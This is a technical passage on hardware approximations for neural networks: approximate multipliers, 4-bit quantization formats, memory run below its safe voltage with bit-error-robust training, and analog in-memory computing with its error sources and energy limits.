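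Multipliers that score similarly on several error metrics can still affect a network's accuracy very differently. Two of the 7-bit multipliers that Meng and colleagues tested, 081 and 08E, have almost the same error rate (97.3% and 97.5%), mean absolute error and maximum error. In VGG19, an image classifier, 081 reduced accuracy to 9.8%, about the same as guessing among ten categories, while 08E reduced it to 71.9%. Bias is a plausible explanation, but Meng and colleagues do not list the signed mean errors needed to check it.

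Another possible explanation is that the metrics count all inputs equally, while a network uses some far more often than others. ReLU produces many zeros, for example, and Armeniakos and colleagues report a finding that high accuracy requires exact multiplication by zero. Some designers therefore scale each error by how often the weight involved occurs in the trained network.

Bias is also the easiest kind of error to remove. The weights are known after training, so a designer can calculate the mean error for each weight, add these up for each neuron and include the total in the constant that the neuron already adds, which needs no extra hardware. In one case in the survey by Armeniakos and colleagues, this correction increased the energy saving 1.4 times at the same limit on accuracy loss. The correction doesn't remove the spread of the errors around their mean, and two studies in the survey,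 one comparing 600 multipliers, conclude that this spread is more important than the bias.

An experiment by Alahakoon and colleagues on a programmable chip fits this conclusion. They ran a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using a version of Mitchell's multiplier with an adjustable correction. Accuracy was 72.4% without the correction and 75.8% at the setting with almost no bias. The highest accuracy, 77.5%, came at a setting with more bias but the smallest spread.

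Some errors are predictable enough to correct while the chip is running. If a multiplier skips the rows of partial products for the lowest m bits of the activation x, its error is exactly w × (x mod 2^m), where w is the weight. To estimate the total error, the chip can add up these remainders and multiply the sum by the average weight, which takes one extra column of MAC units. Across several networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, this correction improved accuracy by an average of 3.6 points for m = 1 and 21 points for m = 3.

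### Libraries and layer-by-layer choice

Instead of inventing a multiplier for each chip, designers can choose one from EvoApprox8b, a library of approximate adders and multipliers that Mrazek and colleagues published in 2017. An evolutionary algorithm produced the circuits by randomly changing their gates and connections and keeping the variants with a better balance of resource use and error. The library covers many levels of power and accuracy, so researchers often use it to compare methods. Of its 8-bit multipliers that Meng and colleagues tested, 17R6 uses the least power, at 4.6 microwatts, compared with 22.9 for an exact multiplier.

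Since some layers tolerate more error than others, a chip can also contain several kinds of multiplier and assign each layer to one of them. With ten multipliers and 49 layers, 10⁴⁹ assignments are possible, too many to test. ALWANN, a method that Armeniakos and colleagues describe, searches them with a genetic algorithm. It then replaces each weight with the value whose approximate products come closest, on average, to the exact products of the original weight. In a 49-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the method saved 17% of the energy without retraining or loss of accuracy.

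### Retraining around a multiplier

More aggressive approximation usually requires retraining. A computer typically simulates the approximate multiplier during retraining, and the weights adapt to its errors. The simulation looks up each product in a table, which for a 7-bit multiplier has 2¹⁴ entries and takes up only 32 kilobytes. In 2018, He and colleagues combined such simulation with their sensitivity penalty, applying the penalty first and the simulated errors afterwards.

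Training also requires the slope of each product, which is how much the product changes when one of its factors changes. The output of a truncated multiplier rises in steps. Between jumps its slope is zero, and a slope of zero cannot guide training. Most methods therefore use the slope of an exact multiplier instead. If the weight is 10, the exact product rises by 10 for each increase of 1 in the activation. Meng and colleagues use either the average slope of the approximate multiplier, which is 9.07 for their truncated 7-bit design, or the slope of a locally smoothed version of its output.

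They tested this on VGG19 and CIFAR-10. The table shows some of their results, with the better of their two methods in the last column. The errors are percentages of roughly the largest number the output can represent.

| Multiplier | Power (microwatts) | Mean absolute error | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact 8-bit | 22.9 | 0 | – | 92.5% |
| Evolved 8-bit (17R6) | 4.6 | 0.67% | 9.8% | 85.7% |
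| Exact 7-bit | 15.7 | 0 | – | 92.1% |
| Truncated 7-bit | 9.0 | 0.49% | 8.2% | 88.4% |
| Evolved 7-bit (06Q) | 7.9 | 0.24% | 67.1% | 91.8% |

The evolved 7-bit multiplier uses half the power of an exact one and lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points. Across 14 multipliers, retraining raised average accuracy from 23% to 80% with the exact slope and to 85% with the new slopes.

The choice of slope made a larger difference in harder tests. Meng and colleagues retrained four vision transformers, image classifiers with the same basic design as language models, on 100,000 ImageNet pictures. With a multiplier that uses 45% of the power of an exact one, retraining with the exact slope left two networks below 1% accuracy. Retraining with the average slope raised these two to around 70%, but all four remained 4 to 9 points below their original accuracy.

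Many approximate multipliers give exact results for certain weights, whatever the activation. Saha and colleagues found 80 such values among the 256 possible 8-bit weights for one group of multipliers, and retrained networks to use almost only these. A final rounding step removes the one exception. On ImageNet, this reduced the accuracy loss of ResNet-18 from 17.1 percentage points to 0.6, and that of MobileNetV2, a network for phones, from 4.2 to 2.3. With multipliers that are exact for only about a dozen values, ResNet-18 still reached 65.5% accuracy, but MobileNetV2 fell to 15.2%.

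After this retraining, the multiplier makes no errors. The only remaining approximation is that the weights have fewer possible values, as they do under quantization. The natural alternative is therefore an exact multiplier for weights with fewer bits, which requires no search for suitable values.

### From the multiplier to the whole chip

Reported energy savings depend heavily on which exact multiplier is used as the baseline. Armeniakos and colleagues give the example of a network with 8-bit activations and 4-bit weights. Its approximate multipliers use 70% less energy than exact 8-bit multipliers but only 15% less than exact multipliers that take one 8-bit and one 4-bit input, so most of the 70% comes from the shorter weights.

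Energy savings also shrink on harder tasks. On handwritten digits, one 8-bit design in the survey cut energy use by 77% and accuracy by 0.09 points. For MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100, another cut energy use by 19% and accuracy by 2 points.

Most of these figures cover only the arithmetic. Meng and colleagues' figures are estimates from design software for a single multiplier with random inputs. If multipliers use a fifth of a chip's energy, halving their consumption saves 10% of the total. Where DRAM uses 80% of the system's energy, eliminating the multipliers' consumption entirely would save at most 20%.

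For a language model serving a single user, the saving is smaller still. The 70-billion-weight model described earlier uses about 5.6 joules per token to read its 16-bit weights and 0.02 joules for arithmetic. Halving the arithmetic energy would save 0.01 joules, whereas storing each weight in 4.5 bits would save about 4 joules.

### Quantization and shared scale factors

Quantization means storing or computing numbers with fewer bits, so that each is rounded to one of a few levels. Quantization is the form of approximation that mainstream accelerators adopted. Google's first TPU and Samsung's phone processor both used 8-bit MAC units, and Armeniakos and colleagues report that 8-bit integers can give almost the same accuracy as 32-bit floating point.

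Four-bit arithmetic is more difficult because it allows so few values. The usual 4-bit floating-point format has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Small groups of numbers therefore share a scale factor that brings them into this range.

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.30. Dividing it by a scale factor of 0.05 gives 6, the largest available value. A weight of 0.12 becomes 2.4, which the hardware rounds to 2 and later reads as 0.10. A weight of 0.01 becomes 0.2 and rounds to 0. A single outlier can therefore make the small weights in its group round to 0, but it doesn't affect other groups.

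Nvidia's current Blackwell chips support two versions of this scheme. MXFP4 uses groups of 32 numbers, and its scale factors must be powers of two. The example would need a scale of 1/16, so 0.30 would become 4.8, round to 4 and scale back to 0.25. NVFP4 uses groups of 16 and stores each scale in 8-bit floating point, which allows values between the powers of two. A further 32-bit scale covers the whole matrix. NVFP4 takes about 4.5 bits per number, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4.

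*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report by Nvidia, compares NVFP4 with MXFP4 by training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss, which would cancel out much of the benefit of 4-bit arithmetic.

### Stochastic rounding

Rounding to the nearest level always turns 2.4 into 2. If many similar values occur, the errors add up. Stochastic rounding chooses between the two neighbouring levels at random and favours the closer one. It turns 2.4 into 2 with a probability of 60% and into 3 with a probability of 40%, so the average is

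0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4.

Stochastic rounding removes the bias but increases the spread. The squared error of nearest rounding here is 0.4² = 0.16. For stochastic rounding, it averages 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, which is 50% more.

Nvidia's researchers use stochastic rounding only for gradients, the slopes that determine how training changes the weights. Training adds up gradients over so many steps that a small bias can push the weights steadily in the wrong direction, while random errors largely cancel. They found stochastic rounding essential for training a model with 12 billion parameters. It made the results worse for weights and activations, so rounding to the nearest level is better for these.

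### Four-bit training and inference

Nvidia's researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model in 4-bit precision on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss stayed within 1% of an 8-bit version's for most of the run, and the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did worse on coding, scoring 56.7% against 59.5%, although the researchers suspect that noise in the tests explains some of the difference.

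Only part of the training used four bits. Training failed when every linear layer (a matrix multiplication) used four bits, so about 16% of these layers stayed in the 16-bit format bfloat16. The attention calculations, the sums inside each matrix product, and the master copy of the weights also stayed in higher precision. On Blackwell chips, 4-bit matrix arithmetic runs two to three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic and takes about half the memory. The report gives no energy measurements.

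Nvidia then used the method to train models it released. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model trained in NVFP4 on a 25-trillion-token dataset. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports what its developers believe is the largest NVFP4 training run so far. They compared parts of the run with training in bfloat16 and found that the loss differed by less than 0.4% on average. The last 16 of the model's 108 layers stayed in higher precision.

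Model releases now normally include 4-bit versions for everyday use. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) lists NVFP4 versions of both its models alongside the 16-bit ones. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) presents a format for Huawei's chips, so 4-bit training is not limited to Nvidia's hardware.

### Why rounding prevailed

The main reason is probably that shorter numbers take less energy to store and move as well as to multiply. An approximate 8-bit multiplier still needs 8-bit inputs, so it doesn't reduce the energy used to store and move them.

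Using shorter numbers often saves more multiplier power than approximation does. Meng and colleagues measured an exact 4-bit multiplier at 3.0 microwatts, less than any of their approximate 8-bit designs. There is also less to gain from approximating a 4-bit multiplier. Removing two columns saved another 21% but reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 on ImageNet to 0.1% before retraining. Retraining restored it to 67.6%, compared with 71.0% for the 32-bit original.

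Rounding is also much easier to manage than the errors of an approximate multiplier. For a number within range, the rounding error is at most half the gap between neighbouring levels, and any computer can reproduce it exactly. Developers choose in software which layers to round and how, so they can return a sensitive layer to 16 bits after the chip is finished. An approximate multiplier's errors are built into the circuit. They depend on both inputs, often irregularly, and a network that has adapted to one multiplier may fail on another.

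Approximate multipliers are less practical in a chip that has to run many customers' models, because each model might need retraining, which can be impossible if the chip's owner has no access to the training data. Testing is also slow. Saha and colleagues found that simulating approximate multipliers on ordinary processors took 2 to 10 times as long as running the same networks with exact arithmetic. Approximate multipliers make more sense in a small device that runs one network for years, because a designer can adapt the hardware and the network to each other once. Researchers have also proposed using an approximate multiplier as a defence against adversarial inputs, because its errors are irregular.

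## Running memory below its safe voltage

Besides storing numbers in fewer bits, a chip can save memory energy by running the memory at a lower voltage. But some memory cells then fail and flip bits, regardless of how important those bits are.

### Voltage, energy and failing cells

Dynamic energy, the energy used to switch bits, is proportional to the square of the voltage V, because charging a wire of capacitance C takes ½CV² of energy. Cutting the voltage by 15% therefore saves about 28% of the dynamic energy, since 0.85² ≈ 0.72.

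On-chip memory, or SRAM, stores each bit in a loop of two small circuits, each holding the other's output steady. Manufacturing leaves the transistors slightly unequal, and the more unequal they are, the more voltage the cell needs to work reliably. Most cells would work far below the normal voltage. As the voltage drops, the weakest few cells fail first, and then the number of failures climbs steeply, like the share of a bell curve beyond a cutoff as the cutoff moves from the tail towards the middle.

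*Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2020) reports measurements from 32 memory arrays with about a million cells in all. The share of wrong bits rose exponentially as the voltage dropped below the lowest error-free level. At the voltage where 1% of bits were wrong, each access used about 30% less energy than at the lowest error-free voltage. Since energy scales with the square of voltage, that corresponds to a voltage cut of about 16%.

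The power saving depends on the baseline voltage. In *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories*, Gao, Yin and colleagues (2026) quote a 72% saving in dynamic power for another memory at the same error rate. Chips normally run with a safety margin above the lowest error-free voltage, and much of the 72% probably comes from removing that margin, which causes no errors.

The usual error-correcting code (ECC) cannot handle a 1% bit error rate. It adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data and can repair one wrong bit among them. At 1%, 13.5% of 64-bit words contain two or more wrong bits, so the network has to tolerate the errors itself. About 8% of its 8-bit weights have at least one wrong bit. The sum of the squared errors in the weights is slightly larger than the sum of the squared weights. Rounding the weights to 8 bits produces a total squared error about 2,000 times smaller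 than the sum of the squared weights.

### Limiting the harm of one flip

In a longer study, *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021), Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues combine a carefully chosen number format, a limit on the size of weights, and training with simulated bit errors. Their main test network has 5.5 million weights and classifies the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They flip bits of its stored weights in software and average the accuracy over 50 random patterns of bit errors.

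The number format matters because flipping the top bit of a fixed-point weight shifts it by half the range that the format covers. If all layers share one range, the largest weight in the network determines how far such a flip shifts every other weight. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| 8-bit format | Accuracy, no bit errors | Accuracy, 0.5% bit errors |
|---|---|---|
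| One range for all layers | 95.4% | 9.3% |
| Separate range for each layer | 95.6% | 75.2% |
| Ranges need not be centred on zero | 95.6% | 59.2% |
| Unsigned instead of signed integers | 95.6% | 83.0% |
| Rounding to nearest instead of cutting off | 95.7% | 88.7% |

An ordinary accuracy test would show almost no difference between these formats. Proper rounding, the last change, matters even more with 4-bit weights, where it raised the accuracy of a network with limited weights from 9.6% to 92.3% at a bit error rate of 0.5%.

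Weight clipping forces every weight back into a fixed range, such as −0.1 to 0.1, at each training step. This helps because it makes the network rely on many weights together, so an error in any one of them matters less. Training pushes the network toward confident answers, which require large gaps between the scores of the labels, and a network with only small weights has to combine many of them to produce those gaps. Clipping also limits the change from a bit flip to about 0.1, but that alone would not help, because dividing all the weights of a layer by ten also divides its output by ten and leaves the relative error the same.

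Suppose a neuron has ten inputs, all equal to 1, and its weighted sum should be 1. Without clipping, training might produce one weight of 1 and nine near 0. The number format must then cover −1 to 1, so flipping the top bit of any weight changes the sum by about 1. If weights are clipped to between −0.1 and 0.1, all ten must be 0.1, and the same flip changes the sum by only about 0.1.

Stutz and colleagues tested this explanation by training a clipped network with a target confidence of only 90%, which removes much of the need for large gaps. At 1% bit errors, its accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 86.9% for the same network trained with the usual target and 68.0% for an unclipped one. Clipping therefore helped very little without the usual confidence target. Tightening the limit to 0.025 left the network unable to produce confident answers, and its accuracy without bit errors fell to 92.9%.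 A separate limit for each layer worked better than a single one, since layers differ widely in the size of their weights.

Yayla and Kumar (2026), in *MCEL*, train networks directly for a large gap between the correct label's score and the others. Their loss function subtracts a fixed margin from the correct label's score during training, so that score has to exceed the others by more than it otherwise would. The loss also confines all scores to a fixed range so that the margin has a definite meaning. In a 4-bit classifier for pictures of clothing, accuracy at a 1% bit error rate was 15 percentage points higher with this loss than with the ordinary one. Yayla and Kumar see it as a replacement for training with simulated bit errors, which is slow because the computer must decide at random whether to flip each bit.

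### Training with random bit errors

Stutz and colleagues train with bit errors as well as clipping. At each step, the computer clips and rounds the weights and calculates the gradient of the loss. It then flips each stored bit with a fixed probability, such as 1%, and calculates a second gradient with the damaged weights. It uses the sum of the two gradients to update a full-precision copy of the weights, which never contains flipped bits. Each step uses a new random pattern of flips. The flips begin only after the loss has fallen below a set level, because a network trained with them from the start may never learn.

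These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, with a separate clipping limit for each layer:

| Network | No bit errors | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, robust format only | 95.7% | 88.7% | 68.0% | 31.4% |
| 8-bit, with clipping | 95.0% | 93.8% | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| 8-bit, with clipping and 1% bit errors in training | 95.4% | 94.4% | 93.6% | 93.0% |
| 4-bit, with clipping and 1% bit errors in training | 95.2% | 94.1% | 93.4% | 92.5% |

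Clipping accounts for most of the improvement. With both methods, operating at a 1% error rate saves 30% of memory energy and lowers accuracy by about 2 points. The 4-bit network combines this energy saving with the saving from shorter numbers.

Networks tolerate fewer bit errors on harder tasks. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, an error rate of one bit in 100,000 lowered a conventionally quantized network's accuracy by more than 7 points, and training with bit errors helped less than on CIFAR-10.

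Errors in inputs and activations, which usually pass through the same on-chip memory as weights, do more harm than errors in weights. In an 8-bit network trained for errors in its weights, wrong bits at a rate of 0.5% reduced accuracy to 77.6% when they were in the inputs and to 80.2% when they were in the activations. Training with errors in all three places raised both figures to about 86%, but accuracy with no bit errors fell from 95.4% to 90.8%. A chip could keep weights in a separate low-voltage memory, but the design would be less flexible.

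### Why one chip's error pattern is a poor teacher

A chip's weak cells stay in the same places, and a cell that fails at one voltage also fails at lower ones. A manufacturer could therefore map each chip's failing cells and train a network around them. Stutz and colleagues tried this with a fixed pattern in which 2.5% of bits were wrong, and the network reached 92.1% accuracy on that pattern. Accuracy fell to 85.9% when they raised the simulated voltage, even though only 1% of bits were then wrong and all of those had also been wrong during training.

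This is probably because the network had come to depend on the faults. If a cell always flips the top bit of a weight, training can settle on a stored value that is correct only after the flip. If a higher voltage then stops the flip, the weight is off by half its range. Moving the network to another chip removes some of these faults and adds others. On random patterns with 2.5% wrong bits, even a clipped network trained on the fixed pattern reached only 38.4%.

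Training with a new pattern of bit flips at every step prevents the network from adapting to any one pattern, so it has to spread its information widely enough to survive most of them. This robustness carried over to error maps measured on real chips. On a chip with scattered errors, accuracy was 92.4% with about 2.75% of bits wrong. Another chip had errors concentrated in columns, which can affect the top bits of many weights at once, and most of these errors turned a 0 into a 1. The network still reached 92.7% accuracy there with about 1.1% of bits wrong. One trained network can therefore work on many chips and at different voltages.

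### Flips chosen by an attacker

Stutz and colleagues also tested adversarial bit errors. Attackers can cause these errors with Rowhammer, for example, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. The simulated attacker knows the network completely and can flip a limited number of bits, at most one per weight. A search moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss, keeps only the largest changes, reduces each to a single flipped bit, and repeats. The table gives the lowest accuracy from 80 searches with different settings and starting points. The network has 44 million weight bits, and random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

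| Training | No flips | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust format only | 95.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Clipping | 94.7% | 79.5% | 39.2% | 20.9% | 16.1% |
| Clipping and random flips | 94.6% | 85.3% | 66.1% | 45.8% | 19.6% |
| Clipping and adversarial flips | 94.5% | 84.8% | 73.8% | 44.9% | 22.6% |

Training with random bit flips protects a network against a small number of flips chosen by an attacker almost as well as training against the attack itself. This is surprising because training on random noise generally does little against adversarial inputs. The number of random flips may explain it. At a rate of 2%, each training step flips about 880,000 bits, 110,000 of them top bits, so the network learns to tolerate far more damage than 160 random flips would do.

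The protection is nevertheless narrow. About 440,000 random bit flips lowered a similar network's accuracy by only about 2 points, while 320 flips chosen by an attacker lowered this network's accuracy by 28. The most effective attacks made the network give every image the same label, often by changing only its first or last layer. On TinyImageNet, 240 flips reduced every version of the network to below 4% accuracy.

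These figures also depend on how good the search is. An earlier bit-flip attack left the clipped network at 75.0% after 320 flips, and the new search brought it down to 39.2%. A better search might lower the other figures too, so they are upper limits on the protection.

### Main memory and later designs

Separate DRAM chips can also run below their rated voltage. In *EDEN*, Koppula, Orosa and colleagues (2019) reduced both the memory's voltage and the time allowed for its signals to settle before a read. They measured the resulting errors on eight real modules, then retrained networks while raising the error rate in steps, because starting at the full rate could make training collapse. They also placed the data most sensitive to errors in the most reliable parts of the memory.

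For 32-bit floating-point networks, a simple check made the largest difference. If a value read from memory was implausibly large, such as a weight of 100 million in a network whose weights stay below 5, the system replaced it with zero. This raised the tolerable error rate from one bit in 10 million to one in 1,000. After retraining, the networks tolerated errors in 0.5% to 5% of bits while losing less than 1 percentage point of accuracy. In simulations, DRAM energy fell by 21% in ordinary processors, 37% in graphics processors and just over 30% in two accelerators. Only one small network ran on real low-voltage memory modules.

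Koppula and colleagues found that retraining with a poorly fitting error model brought little improvement, whereas Stutz and colleagues found that training on random error patterns carried over well to real chips. Clipping may explain part of the difference, since it makes a network more tolerant of bit flips wherever they occur.

Recent designs for language models mostly protect the important bits and accept errors only in the rest. *SHIELD* (Zhang and Fong, 2026) applies this to embedded DRAM, an on-chip memory that loses its charge unless the chip keeps refreshing it. For certain 16-bit activations, output quality fell rapidly above one wrong bit in a million when errors could hit any bit, but the activations tolerated error rates of up to 25% when only the fraction bits were exposed. The chip uses these activations for less than 1.5 milliseconds, so the design never refreshes their fraction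 bits. It refreshes the fraction bits of longer-lived values about every 1.2 milliseconds instead of every 0.045. This cuts refresh energy by 35%. The most this approach could save is 44%, because nine of the 16 bits still need refreshing at the full rate.

In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) flipped bits at every position in 16 models. They concluded that the lowest six bits of FP16 numbers and the lowest four of bfloat16 numbers need no protection, even without retraining. Their proposed SRAM holds 40 of every 136 bits at 1.2 volts instead of 1.8. Because energy scales with the square of voltage, this should save 56% on those bits, or about 16% overall, close to the 17% they report for bfloat16. But after subtracting the energy needed to pass signals between the two voltages, they report a net saving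 of 6.3 femtojoules per access, which by their other figures appears to be less than 1% of the energy of an access.

Networks with one-bit weights have no low-order bits to sacrifice, but every flip in a weight matrix changes a weight by the same amount. Gao and colleagues found that a text classifier with one-bit weights and 4-bit activations kept its accuracy of about 91% until roughly 5% of its weight bits were wrong, and fell to 66% at 10%. Protecting around 5% of the weights recovered most of the lost accuracy. To avoid storing a list of the protected weights' positions, Gao and colleagues reorder the rows and columns of the matrices, which gathers most of the critical weights at the start of each matrix without changing the network's output.

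## Matrix multiplication with currents and charges

Lowering the voltage reduces the energy of each memory access, but the chip still has to read every weight and carry it to an arithmetic unit. Analog in-memory computing leaves the weights in memory and multiplies by them there, using currents or charges. The multiplication itself takes very little energy. Most of the energy goes into keeping the errors small and converting numbers to analog signals and back.

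### One product through a crossbar

A crossbar is a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing. The cell's conductance, which is the current it passes per volt, represents a weight. After writing the weights, the chip multiplies by them in four steps, as Huang (2022) explains in *Reliability and Security of Compute-in-Memory Based Deep Neural Network Accelerators*. Digital-to-analog converters turn the activations into voltages and apply one to each row. Each cell passes a current equal to its conductance times its voltage (Ohm's law). The currents in each column flow into one wire, where they add up. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) at the end of each column turns the total into a digital number.

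Suppose a column has two cells with conductances of 20 and 5 microsiemens (µS), and the chip applies 0.2 volts to the first and 0.1 volts to the second. The currents are

20 µS × 0.2 V = 4 µA and 5 µS × 0.1 V = 0.5 µA,

so the column carries 4.5 µA. If 5 µS represents a weight of 1 and 0.1 V an activation of 1, then each 0.5 µA counts as 1 and the result is 9. This is correct, since 4 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 9.

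If the first cell's conductance is 5% too high, it passes 4.2 µA and the total is 4.7 µA, which represents 9.4. A converter that returns whole numbers rounds this to 9, which removes the error. If the conductance is 10% too high, the total is 4.9 µA and the converter returns 10.

All the columns work at the same time, so a crossbar with 256 rows and 256 columns performs 65,536 MACs at once but needs only 256 input and 256 output conversions. Designers split a larger matrix across several crossbars, and digital circuits add the partial results.

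Producing 256 different voltages accurately is difficult, so many chips encode the activations differently. Some apply a fixed voltage for a time proportional to the activation and measure the total charge. Others send the activation one bit at a time, multiply each result by the power of two for that bit, and add them up.

A conductance cannot be negative, so most designs represent each weight by a pair of cells and subtract one current from the other. According to *RACE-AIMC* (2026), a positive weight w sets the pair to

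G⁺ = G_min + (w / w_max)(G_max − G_min) and G⁻ = G_min,

where G_min and G_max are the lowest and highest conductances of a cell and w_max is the largest weight in the layer. For a negative weight, the two cells swap roles. If the second weight in the example were −1 and G_min were zero, the positive wire would carry 4 µA and the negative wire 0.5 µA. The difference of 3.5 µA represents 7, which is 4 × 2 − 1 × 1.

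Capacitors can do the same computation with charge. In the simplest version, SRAM stores one-bit weights, and each cell charges a small capacitor to the input voltage if its weight is 1 and leaves it uncharged if its weight is 0. The chip then connects all the capacitors in a column, and their charges even out. Four equal capacitors at 1, 0, 1 and 1 volts settle at 0.75 volts, the average of the four products. No current flows through the cells after that, and the weights are exact because the memory is digital.

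### Where the errors come from

Programming noise, the error made when the chip writes a weight, depends on the memory technology. In phase-change memory, a current pulse heats a small volume of material and leaves part crystalline, which conducts well, and part amorphous, which conducts poorly. The size of the amorphous part sets the conductance, and identical pulses give different conductances. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh et al., 2022) presents an IBM chip that therefore writes by trial and error. It applies a pulse, measures the cell and adjusts the next pulse, up to 30 times. It stops early if the conductance is close enough to its target, within about 6% of the maximum conductance when one device stores the weight, or 3% when two devices share it.

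Le Gallo and colleagues separated programming noise from other errors by writing a random matrix into every core, sending 2,048 random input vectors through each, and calculating which weights best fit the outputs. With one device per weight, the difference between these weights and the intended ones accounted for nearly all of the error. With two devices per weight, programming noise fell and the other errors became noticeable.

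Read noise changes each time the chip uses a cell. Defects in the material trap and release electrons, which makes the conductance fluctuate, and the random thermal motion of electrons adds noise in every wire and amplifier. If a chip sends its activations one bit at a time, some of this noise averages out, because read noise varies from bit to bit while programming noise stays the same.

Phase-change cells also drift as the amorphous material slowly settles into a more stable structure. Their conductance at time t follows

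G(t) = G(t₀) (t/t₀)^(−ν),

where t₀ is the time of the first measurement and ν is the drift exponent. If ν is 0.05, the conductance falls by 11% each time the cell's age grows tenfold. A chip could correct this by multiplying all its results by one factor if every cell had the same exponent. But suppose one cell has an exponent of 0.04 and another 0.06. When they are a thousand times as old as at the first measurement, a correction based on the average leaves one cell 7% too high and the other 7% too low. On IBM's chip, the error therefore grew over time despite such a correction.

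Wires have resistance, so cells at the far end of a column receive less than the intended voltage. If 1,000 cells each send 0.1 µA down a wire with a resistance of 1 ohm per cell, the voltage drops by about 50 millivolts between the wire's far end and the converter. With 2,000 cells it drops by 200 millivolts, because both the wire's length and its current double. IBM's chip reads its cells at only 100 to 400 millivolts. A cell's error also depends on the other activations, which determine how much current the wire carries, so it varies with the input but is not random.

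Temperature affects flash memory strongly when designers run it at very low currents. Xiao, Feinberg and colleagues (2021), in *On the accuracy of analog neural network inference accelerators*, give the current through such a cell as

I = I₀ exp(−ηqV_T / kT).

V_T is the cell's threshold voltage, which the stored charge controls. T is the absolute temperature, q is the charge of an electron, k is Boltzmann's constant, and η and I₀ are device constants. If ηV_T is 0.1 volts in one cell and 0.2 volts in another, then by this formula alone, warming the chip from 27 to 37 °C raises the first cell's current by 13% and the second's by 28%. Small weights change by a larger percentage than large ones, so a single correction factor cannot fix them all.

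Finally, the ADC rounds each total to one of its levels and clips anything outside its range. A wide range avoids clipping but makes the steps coarser.

### Storing weights in proportion to their size

Instead of pairing cells, a designer can handle negative weights by adding a constant to every weight so that none is negative, and subtracting the effect of the constant afterwards. With 8-bit weights from −128 to 127, this puts a weight of zero at half the maximum conductance, whereas a pair stores zero with both cells at their minimum.

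Most trained weights are close to zero, so the two designs use very different conductances. In the image classifier ResNet50, Xiao and colleagues found an average conductance of about 50% of the maximum with the added constant and 2% with pairs. In many memory devices, the programming error grows with the conductance. If the error is 2% of the conductance, a zero weight stored at half the maximum has an error of 1% of the full range, or about 2.5 of the 255 steps between weights, while the error in a pair is almost zero. The paired design's lower currents also reduce the voltage lost in the wires. In simulations, the design with an added constant was more than 100 times as sensitive to wire resistance as the paired design.

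Xiao and colleagues simulated ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs with errors proportional to each cell's conductance. With paired cells, the network tolerated errors more than ten times as large as it did with the alternative, and it lost almost no accuracy when errors were below 5%. This required a maximum conductance at least 100 times the minimum, because otherwise too much current flows through cells that represent zero.

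The benefit is smaller if the error doesn't shrink with the conductance. When errors had the same absolute size in every cell, accuracy fell to nearly zero once the errors reached 1.25% of the maximum conductance with the added constant, and 4% with pairs. Real devices usually have some of both kinds of error.

Another common design, bit slicing, spreads the bits of each weight over several cells. A weight of 58, for example, becomes 7 and 2, since 58 = 8 × 7 + 2. Each cell then needs only a few clearly separate levels, rather than the many needed to store 58 as a single conductance. However, a column still adds up the errors of all its cells, even when their levels don't overlap, and in this example the error of the top slice is multiplied by eight. Xiao and colleagues found that, in a design based on measured flash cells, one-bit slices raised accuracy only from 74.0% to 75.4% and used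 7.5 times as much energy.

### The energy cost of precision

Thermal noise sets a minimum energy for an analog signal of a given precision. It gives the voltage on a capacitor C a random error with variance kT/C. A converter with B bits divides a voltage range V into 2^B steps, and rounding to the nearest step causes an error with variance (V/2^B)²/12. Suppose the designer allows the thermal noise to be as large as the rounding error:

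kT/C = V² / (12 × 4^B).

The capacitor must then have a size of C = 12kT × 4^B / V², and charging it takes an energy of

½CV² = 6kT × 4^B.

Each extra bit therefore takes four times as much energy. At room temperature, six bits take 0.1 femtojoules, eight take 1.6 and twelve take about 420. The voltage doesn't affect these figures, because a higher voltage allows a smaller capacitor but charging it takes the same energy.

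By comparison, the energy of a digital multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so going from six to eight bits multiplies it by only 1.8. Analog arithmetic is therefore most attractive at low precision. In *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization*, Rojkov, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) put the practical limit at about 8 bits.

Networks vary widely in how much precision they need. *Fundamental Limits on Energy-Delay-Accuracy of In-memory Architectures in Inference Applications* (Gonugondla, Sakr and colleagues, 2020) expresses this precision as a signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the correct results divided by the variance of their errors. Each extra bit of precision adds about 6 decibels, a factor of four. To stay within 1% of their floating-point accuracy, common image networks needed between 10 and 40 decibels, depending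 on the network and the layer. At the thermal limit, a layer that needs 40 decibels takes 1,000 times as much signal energy as a layer that needs 10.

More signal energy does not reduce every error. Doubling the read voltage doubles both the correct current and the error from a wrongly programmed cell. Beyond a certain point, only better memory cells or several cells per weight can improve the result.

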